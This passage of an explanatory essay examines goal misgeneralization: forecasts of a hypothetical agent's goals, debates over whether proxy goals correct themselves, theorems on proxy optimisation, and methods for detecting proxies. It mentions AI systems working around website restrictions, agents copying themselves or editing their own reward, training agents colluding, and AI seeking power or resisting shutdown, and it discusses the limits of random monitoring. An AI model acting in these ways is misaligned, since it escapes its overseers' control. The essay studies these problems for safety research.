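| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies or instrumentally convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
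| Goals the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Goals the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of the written or intended goals | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |

These are guesses about an imaginary system, and the forecasters say they are extremely uncertain. Their estimates for reward itself range from 5% to 50%, which suggests the evidence did little to settle the question. The first row combines narrow proxies with broadly useful goals, so it doesn't show how likely any forecaster considered a goal like the score counter.

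They agreed most closely that the agent's goals would depend on its situation. Kokotajlo thinks such an agent might follow consistent goals in familiar conditions but act "unpredictably (yet still highly competently)" in very unfamiliar ones. He compares this to two friends who share much the same values but disagree sharply about strange thought experiments in a philosophy class. Either friend might even have answered differently after seeing a different film the day before. If AI agents are like this, designers face a harder problem than discovering a hidden goal, because the agent may not settle on a goal until the new situation arises.

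### The intended goal also fits

The case against expecting proxies, as Kokotajlo gives it, is that the intended goal also fits good behaviour in training, so it is unclear why the agent wouldn't learn that goal instead.

Whether proxy goals make capable agents unpredictable depends on which goals the training method favours, and experiments on this have had mixed results. The number of goals that fit the training record doesn't settle the question, because those goals are not all equally likely to be learned. Even if a thousand goals fit, the intended one could still be much more likely than all the others together.

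In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that natural selection could not have aimed people's desires directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness from human text early in its development. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks that having them so early makes them more likely to shape its goals.

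He also objects to the argument in its most general form. Countless rules fit any limited set of training examples but disagree on other cases. If that alone made later behaviour unreliable, machine learning would hardly ever work on new cases, and it often does.

These objections weaken a confident prediction that an agent will have the wrong goal, but they do less to show that designers can rely on its having the right one. Suppose each training run has a 90% chance of producing the intended goal. A company that trains ten agents independently then has a 65% chance of getting at least one with a different goal, and it may not be able to tell which from its training records.

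The most likely rival goal may also be very close to the intended one. Kokotajlo describes a system that learns to value a loose version of honesty, because a strict version would sometimes stop it from finishing its tasks. It would answer honestly most of the time, so the difference would be hard to detect.

### Good behaviour often carries over

Trained agents often behave well in situations that differ from their training. Kokotajlo describes the mouse in the cheese maze as walking past cheese that was outside its usual corner, but the mouse that Mini and colleagues studied reached such cheese more than half the time.

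Carlsmith thinks that language models have done much better than this, and that people worried about AI tend to count only the failures. If the bizarre behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 chatbot, is evidence that it is hard to give AI good goals, the scarcity of similar incidents is evidence that it is easier. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Other cases support the worry, such as those in 2026 in which Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites.

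Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that chatbots usually behave well in ordinary use. They argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because its intelligence would give it many more options. A trader that becomes rich enough to move prices is in this position even if it stays in the same market, because its success gives it choices it never had before.

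Carlsmith replies that the change need not be so large. Developers could increase a system's abilities while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work. If the system cannot tell which tasks they will check, the unchecked tasks don't differ from training in any way it could act on.

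Random checks work best against failures that recur. Suppose developers check 1% of tasks and a system misbehaves in one task in a thousand. Over a million tasks, it will misbehave about a thousand times, and they should catch about ten of these. But if it misbehaves only once, they have a 99% chance of missing it. Good behaviour so far is therefore less reassuring when a single failure could be disastrous.

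### Whether the mistake corrects itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is otherwise pessimistic about future AI, objects that an agent might lose its proxy goal through experience if it keeps learning.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considers agents that choose plans using a learned estimate of how good each plan is. The CoinRun agent's critic produced such estimates, though that agent did not use them to plan. In an unfamiliar situation, the estimate may be wrong, so the agent may choose a bad plan. But after carrying out the plan, the agent corrects the estimate using the reward it receives.

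In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes argues that goal misgeneralization therefore usually corrects itself. He imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button. The agent might expect a video of the button to be just as good. When it watches one and gets no reward, it learns that the video isn't the real thing.

The dollar-seeking trader would get a clear correction from its first trade in the new market, but it could lose most of its money before its goal changed. If the change took five such trades and the trader lost half its money on each, its $1,000 would shrink to $31.25.

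The round-number seeker might learn more slowly because it still makes a small profit in the new market. Under a simple method like REINFORCE, any profit makes the choice that earned it more likely. Unless the trader sometimes buys X, it will never learn from its rewards that it could do better.

Byrnes recognises that correction fails when an action is irreversible, such as when an agent copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward. The harm happens before the reward can change the agent's estimate.

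An agent may also avoid an experience that would change its values. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would feel rewarding and probably make them want more, but their present values keep them from trying it. Their refusal is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer who wanted them to follow the reward would consider it a failure, and one that never corrects itself because they never experience the reward.

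*More examples of goal misgeneralization* replies more broadly that even an agent that never stops learning has to act on what it has learned so far, so every action is a kind of test. The tree-chopping agent learned continually but cut down nearly all the trees before it learned restraint.

Learning can also damage a goal that started out good. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may start treating an objection as a reason to comply, which would also help the few who mean harm.

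Self-correction is therefore most plausible for an agent that makes many small, reversible choices and soon receives an accurate reward for each, as a trader with a limited account roughly does. It is less plausible for an agent that plans a decade of medical research, because nobody can quickly tell how good its plan was. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes still lists goal misgeneralization as one of the two main ways an AI's goals can go wrong.

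### Goals that need not survive extreme optimisation

Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how accurate an AI's goals have to be. He accepts that if an AI pursued some long-term state of the world as hard as possible, and its idea of that state was slightly wrong, the result would probably be almost worthless to people. But he does not think developers have to build such an AI. He thinks they need one that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown.

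Carlsmith gives the example of a program with a slightly odd concept of a cat. It can still recognise the cats in most new photographs. But if it searches for the most cat-like image possible, it looks for whatever best fits its odd concept, and the result may not look like a cat to a person. Carlsmith thinks refusing a forbidden action is more like recognising a cat, because the AI has to notice that the action is forbidden but doesn't have to find the most permissible action.

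In another example, an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agreed with honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. The AI may still behave honestly in the new situations it meets, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can agree about nearly every everyday case. Where the two concepts differ, the AI might behave oddly rather than try to take over the world.

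But useful agents also pursue outcomes, which gives them a reason to look for actions that their prohibitions miss. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Suppose a profit-seeking trader rejects any trade it recognises as market manipulation but fails to recognise 1% of manipulative trades. If it considers trades at random, and one in a hundred is manipulative, a manipulative trade will pass its check about once in every 10,000 trades considered. But if it searches through 1,000 different ways of manipulating the market, it will almost certainly find at least one that passes, assuming its mistakes are independent.

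Part of Carlsmith's answer is to restrict what an AI can do. If the trader had only ten kinds of manipulation available, its chance of finding one that passed would be about 10%. He adds that an AI with some desire for power might still not try to seize it, because it could also be averse to the methods required or to the risk of failure. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume an AI so dominant that it could take over with almost no downside.

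This reply is strongest for AI systems of moderate ability, which developers can still restrict and check. Carlsmith hopes such systems could help make later ones safe. If an AI is smarter than people and has strange motives, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on it to turn down opportunities for power.

Carlsmith's objection seriously weakens the claim that any imperfect goal leads to catastrophe, but it is less effective against the claim that proxy goals make agents hard to predict. He agrees that when an AI's concepts differ from people's, it is harder to know how the AI will apply them in a new case.

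### Whether every proxy does harm in the end

Pursuing a proxy can also do harm when everyone knows exactly what the proxy is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and gives a robot an objective that leaves some of them out. Since the person chooses the objective, this is a model of reward misspecification. But the mathematics does not depend on where the objective came from, so it could also describe a goal that formed in training.

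In the paper's main example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only A and B, which are easier to measure.

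Suppose that A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero. If the system raises A and B together and uses all the available resources, the result is:

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | System's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

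The system does good at first but later does harm, and by the end it has given up all diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from the objective is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little further to raise a feature that the objective includes.

This result makes a capable agent more predictable in one respect, because anyone who knows what its goal leaves out can foresee what it will sacrifice. The result doesn't cover the dollar-seeking trader, because the proof assumes that the agent always wants more of something, and that trader has no reason to push the price further once a share costs exactly one dollar. A trader that wanted the highest possible price would fit the assumption better.

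Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that provide at least that much and that the available resources allow is compact, ignoring the minimum for each feature. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or takes true utility below that level. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete objective will eventually push true utility below any level, however low, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough.

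The philosopher Sven Neth thinks this condition does not explain why proxies do harm. *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. An agent that cares only about happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero.

If both features start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, so pursuing the proxy leaves people slightly better off, even though the condition holds in both cases. The harm is small because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −100, the agent would lower it that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would drop to about −96. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a referee described the theorem similarly, as showing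 roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

Neth also finds the condition too strict, because it excludes every measure of utility with a lowest possible value. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can do harm before things get that bad.

He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some neglected feature start above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, pursuing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than when they began. It holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, but not if they both start at 2.

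Actual Balance is plausible for many things that people value. Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. It might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers to publish more, but no number of papers would make up for a total lack of significance. But his result covers only the long run, so it doesn't show whether the department would start to suffer after one year or fifty.

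## Ways to prevent or detect a proxy goal

The basic remedy for a proxy goal is to give the agent cases in which the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. In training, these cases lower the reward of an agent that pursues the proxy. For example, moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels made the agent run past it much less often. In testing, such cases can reveal the proxy before it does harm. If the penny-stock trader's designers let it trade $40 and $100 shares in a simulated market, a dollar-seeker will buy share Y as soon as they offer it.

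Designers who don't suspect the price have no particular reason to vary it. Suppose 20 features of the market never changed during training. Varying each one separately takes 20 tests, but a proxy may depend on two features together, which adds 190 tests, and there are over a million possible combinations in all. Designers also can't list a feature they haven't noticed, such as the separate red and green pictures that determined which objects the maze agents chased. More training of the same kind cannot correct the proxy if no training case distinguishes it from the intended goal, a condition that Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity.

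### Searching for the agent's worst cases

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose that a program should search for distinguishing cases during training. It looks for situations in which the agent has high regret:

regret = best achievable reward − the agent's reward

When the dollar-seeker chooses between X, Y and Z, it loses $500. The best achievable result is a $120 profit, so its regret is $620.

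Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of situations. Suppose the two goals recommend different trades in 1% of training markets, and the dollar-seeker makes $100 less than it could in each of those. Its average shortfall is $1 per market, the same as that of a clumsy profit-seeker that makes $1 less than it could in every market.

| Trader | Average regret in training | Worst regret in any market |
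|---|---|---|
| Perfect profit-seeker | $0 | $0 |
| Clumsy profit-seeker | $1 | $1 |
| Dollar-seeker | $1 | $100 |

Average reward does not distinguish the clumsy profit-seeker from the dollar-seeker, so training that gets within $1 of the best average could produce either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train the agent against an adversary, a program that chooses training situations to make the agent's regret as high as possible. Against the dollar-seeker, the adversary would choose only markets from the 1%, where each trade costs the agent $100. The objective is called minimax expected regret because the agent minimises the maximum regret the adversary can cause.

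An adversary that sought low reward instead of high regret would choose markets where every share collapses. No trader can do well there, so the agent would learn nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in a game where a mouse looks for cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the mazes it collected had walls that cut off the cheese, and the mouse did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has zero regret, so an adversary that seeks regret has no reason to choose it.

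### What the theorems guarantee

In the paper's formal model, a level is one possible situation, such as a maze or a market. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best achievable intended reward by more than C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. Goal misgeneralization is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

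Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so the theorems assume only that it gets within a small margin ε of the best. The first theorem covers ordinary training, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and earns over βC less than it could. This is possible because a policy that earns nothing on the distinguishing levels and acts perfectly on the rest loses at most α on average in training, which is within the margin. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a policy. If distinguishing markets rise from 1% in training to 90% in use, the dollar-seeker's average loss rises from $1 to $90.

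The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward in use. It holds for any proxy and any values of α and β. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most ε therefore has average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in use.

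This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose. If the market simulator has no shares above a dollar, the theorem does not apply to the trader's behavior when shares cost $100.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see which level it is in, as real traders usually can't. Suppose two markets look identical, but share P earns $100 in the first and nothing in the second, while share Q does the reverse. A trader can do no better than choose at random, which gives an expected regret of $50 in each market. Since no policy can lower the worst-case expected regret below $50, training could fail to remove a proxy that costs the trader up to $50 in other markets.

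### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three games on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests. Most of its training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

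With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy in the corner and keys games unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The dish was a likely proxy only because the researchers had made it easy to detect, by giving the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust.

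The regret-based methods kept a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on levels from it. The simpler method drew its levels from the ordinary training mix. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also made altered copies of levels it had already used. In the corner game, both methods prevented the failure when 1% of the levels in the training mix were distinguishing. The best version of ACCEL prevented it in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing.

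Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish game, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy goal when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. When the share was lower, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step.

When the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze, some agents that could find it in most positions still failed in a few. If the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, the methods also could not produce any, because the alterations in the main experiments could move walls but not the cheese. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere, it prevented the failure even when the mix contained no such levels.

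So designers who use this method need a program that can move the cheese, but they don't need to know that the mouse is drawn to the corner. For the penny-stock trader, they would need a simulator with share prices from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The adversary could then also expose a trader with mixed goals, whose attraction to a dollar costs it little on penny stocks but leads it to choose Y over X. The adversary would miss a proxy that depends on something the simulator never varies, such as the currency.

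### When nobody knows the best possible result

The best version of ACCEL used a path-finding program to calculate the highest achievable reward in each maze. This is seldom possible in complex environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that calculating regret exactly requires the optimal policy, which training is meant to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a practical substitute, the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level. In the keys game, this made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance when there were only three chests, so the regret estimates on those levels were misleading. The same estimate could fail completely for the penny-stock trader. If it has bought Y every time it was offered X, Y and Z, its best result so far is a loss of $500, so its estimated regret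 is zero, although its true regret is $620.

An early system called PAIRED trained a second agent and used the difference between the two agents' rewards as its estimate of regret. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agents learned to collude. Even without collusion, the estimate would be zero if both agents were dollar-seekers. More recently, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and proposes one that identifies them better.

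*Dreaming in Code* avoids estimating regret by favouring levels that the agent solves some of the time. That could work badly against a proxy goal, because a committed dollar-seeker never makes the right trade in a distinguishing market, so the system would not favour those markets.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI becomes more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare cases. But they assume that the reward is reliable in those cases, and a more capable adversary would also find more cases where it isn't. Suppose the simulator wrongly counts the apparent value of unsold shares as profit. A trader could then score highly by pushing up prices. An honest trader would therefore appear to have high regret, and training would teach it to manipulate the market.

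### Learning two rewards and asking which is right

Another approach is to learn several rewards that fit the training data and ask a person to choose between them. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent on the game of the same name, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored, without receiving any reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places and saved images from its first 50 steps in each. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

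A person can choose between the candidates by looking at one high-scoring image for each. The researchers trained the agent for another 100,000 steps on the coin reward and tested it on 50,000 levels. They also tested a "prudent" version that maximised the average of the two candidates, so no person had to choose.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
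| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the chosen reward | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent's 59% means little, because the simple program shows that an agent can collect more than half the coins just by running into them. The agent trained on the chosen reward also turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had left behind. But Armstrong and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward with coins in random places, so it is unclear how many of its failures came from a remaining fault in its goal and how many from monsters and lava.

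*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) had already used a similar method to sort inputs into categories. It trains several candidate classifiers that fit the same training data but respond differently to new data. It also gives a formula for the number of new examples that people must label to pick the best of N candidates with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the difference between the error rates of the best and second-best candidates on the new data. With two candidates, a Δ of 0.5 and 95% confidence, 36 labels are enough. A hundred candidates would require 67, but if Δ falls to 0.1, two candidates require 877. The number of labels needed therefore grows slowly as candidates are added but becomes large when a proxy seldom differs from the intended goal, at least if people label randomly chosen examples.

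*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the CoinRun work, extends the approach to training data in which the misleading feature always accompanies the right answer. Such data cannot determine the correct generalization, so the method learns a set of concepts instead of one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* finds that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data.

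For the penny-stock trader, the candidate goals might be profit and closeness to a dollar. The designers could distinguish between them with a single question, by showing the program shares X and Y and asking which is the better trade. If the trader actually sought round numbers, neither candidate would describe its goal, although retraining it on profit might still correct it.

The prudent version is riskier for the trader, because the result of averaging two rewards depends on their units. If both are in dollars, X has the higher average, but measuring closeness in cents makes its numbers a hundred times larger and gives Y the higher average.

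### Asking a language model what could go wrong

Designers could also ask a language model to suggest proxies that they have overlooked. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this on the mouse whose cheese was always in or near the top right corner. They paused training two thirds of the way through, showed records of the mouse's behaviour to GPT-4, and asked how the mouse's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that training did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

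This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers knew which problem mattered. The paper's example answer lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheeses, and most would apply to almost any maze. The researchers followed up only the one they knew mattered, but designers without that knowledge would have had to investigate all eight.

Nait El Barj and Sautory then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its routes. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's choices and used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes. They repeated this for ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. In the test mazes, the mouse earned more reward than with ordinary training for seven of the sizes and about as much for the other three. The biggest improvement came with a region of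 size 4.

There was no improvement at size 1. The cheese was always in the corner in those mazes, so the reward model could never penalise the mouse for going there instead of to the cheese.

Encouragingly, GPT-4 correctly judged whether the mouse's route reached the cheese 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even though it solved only 10% of the mazes itself.

A language model that read the penny-stock trader's record would probably notice that every share cost less than a dollar, but it could easily miss a proxy that depends on how the trader receives its information. For example, Nait El Barj and Sautory described the mazes to GPT-4 as grids of numbers, which would have hidden a preference for a colour.

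### Reading the policy

If a policy is simple enough to read, designers may be able to spot a proxy before they test for it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a way to train an agent as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal, both of which stayed in the same places during training. The tree showed that the agent had learned a solution specific to that layout. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

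The study presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. The method could still be useful for a simple trading agent. A decision tree that uses the final price's distance from a dollar, and never the purchase price, would reveal the dollar-seeker. The same preference would be much harder to find in a trader built on a language model, which has billions of parameters. Even in the mouse's tiny network, researchers found only some of the ways it kept track of cheese.

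### Retraining after the market changes

Developers can also wait until the agent meets new situations and then train it on those. In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike argues that this turns the problem of proxy goals into the problem of evaluating what an agent does, which developers have to solve anyway. They need a reward they trust in the new situations and a way to detect that conditions have changed. If mistakes could be serious, they also need a way to keep the agent out of danger until it is retrained.

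A small trader meets these conditions unusually well. Its designers can measure profit soon after each sale, set an alarm for any share that costs over a dollar, and let the agent practise with imaginary money. Many other agents have to rely on a reward learned from people's judgements, and that reward may be wrong in new situations. Leike warns that an agent can change its own situation faster than developers update the reward. In his example, an agent that plays board games uses toxic language and drives away some of its users. The remaining users invent different kinds of games, and the agent misunderstands how to win them.

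Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Low Stakes Alignment* that retraining is enough if no small group of decisions can do much harm. The system may behave badly for a while after conditions change, but it will eventually adapt, and the total harm will be small. For example, if the dollar-seeker may spend only $10 on each trade, loses half of it and needs 20 trades to adapt, it loses $100 in total. With $1 million per trade, it would lose $10 million. Like Byrnes's argument that proxy goals correct themselves, this one does not cover irreversible actions.

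Retraining corrects only the proxies that reduce the agent's reward in the new market. For example, training on the choice between X, Y and Z would not change a trader whose goal is the highest final price, because it already buys X.

### Testing on requirements kept out of training

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose a way to judge a model without first identifying its proxy goal. Developers write many specific requirements, train the model on some of them and test it on the others. Each requirement consists of a way to score mistakes, a set of situations, and the highest acceptable average score. The paper calls these requirements "proxies", but they are not proxy goals.

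The proposal aims to minimise the probability that the model fails a requirement drawn at random. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. With a single average score, a car could make up for bad reactions to hazards by imitating people slightly better on ordinary roads. The proposal prevents this by giving no extra credit for exceeding a requirement.

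Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how much testing is needed. Suppose mistakes score between 0 and 1, and developers want to detect a model that exceeds the acceptable score by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements. They draw 120 new requirements at random, test the model on 35 examples of each, and accept it only if it passes every requirement. A model that bad has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The calculation does not depend on how the model works or how large it is.

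Whether the test catches the dollar-seeker depends on the collection from which developers draw the requirements. If the whole collection concerns penny stocks, the dollar-seeker may pass all 120. If 1% of the collection concerns expensive shares, there is a 30% chance that none of the 120 will. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a model to fail up to 5% of requirements, but the guarantee would be of little use to a designer about to move the trader to a market where every share is expensive.

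The guarantee also assumes that developers finish the model before they draw the test requirements. If they use a failure to improve the model, they need new requirements to test the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training the model by repeatedly giving more weight to the requirements it fails, much as the adversary in regret-based training concentrates on levels with high regret. Under their assumptions, this produces a combination of models that meets all the training requirements. They have not proved that it will meet new ones, and they say the main open question is how many training requirements that would take.

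They suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it tests. For example, if the system had learned about markets from price histories adjusted for splits, it might never write a requirement about a reverse split, so a trader that buys shares because they are about to split would pass.
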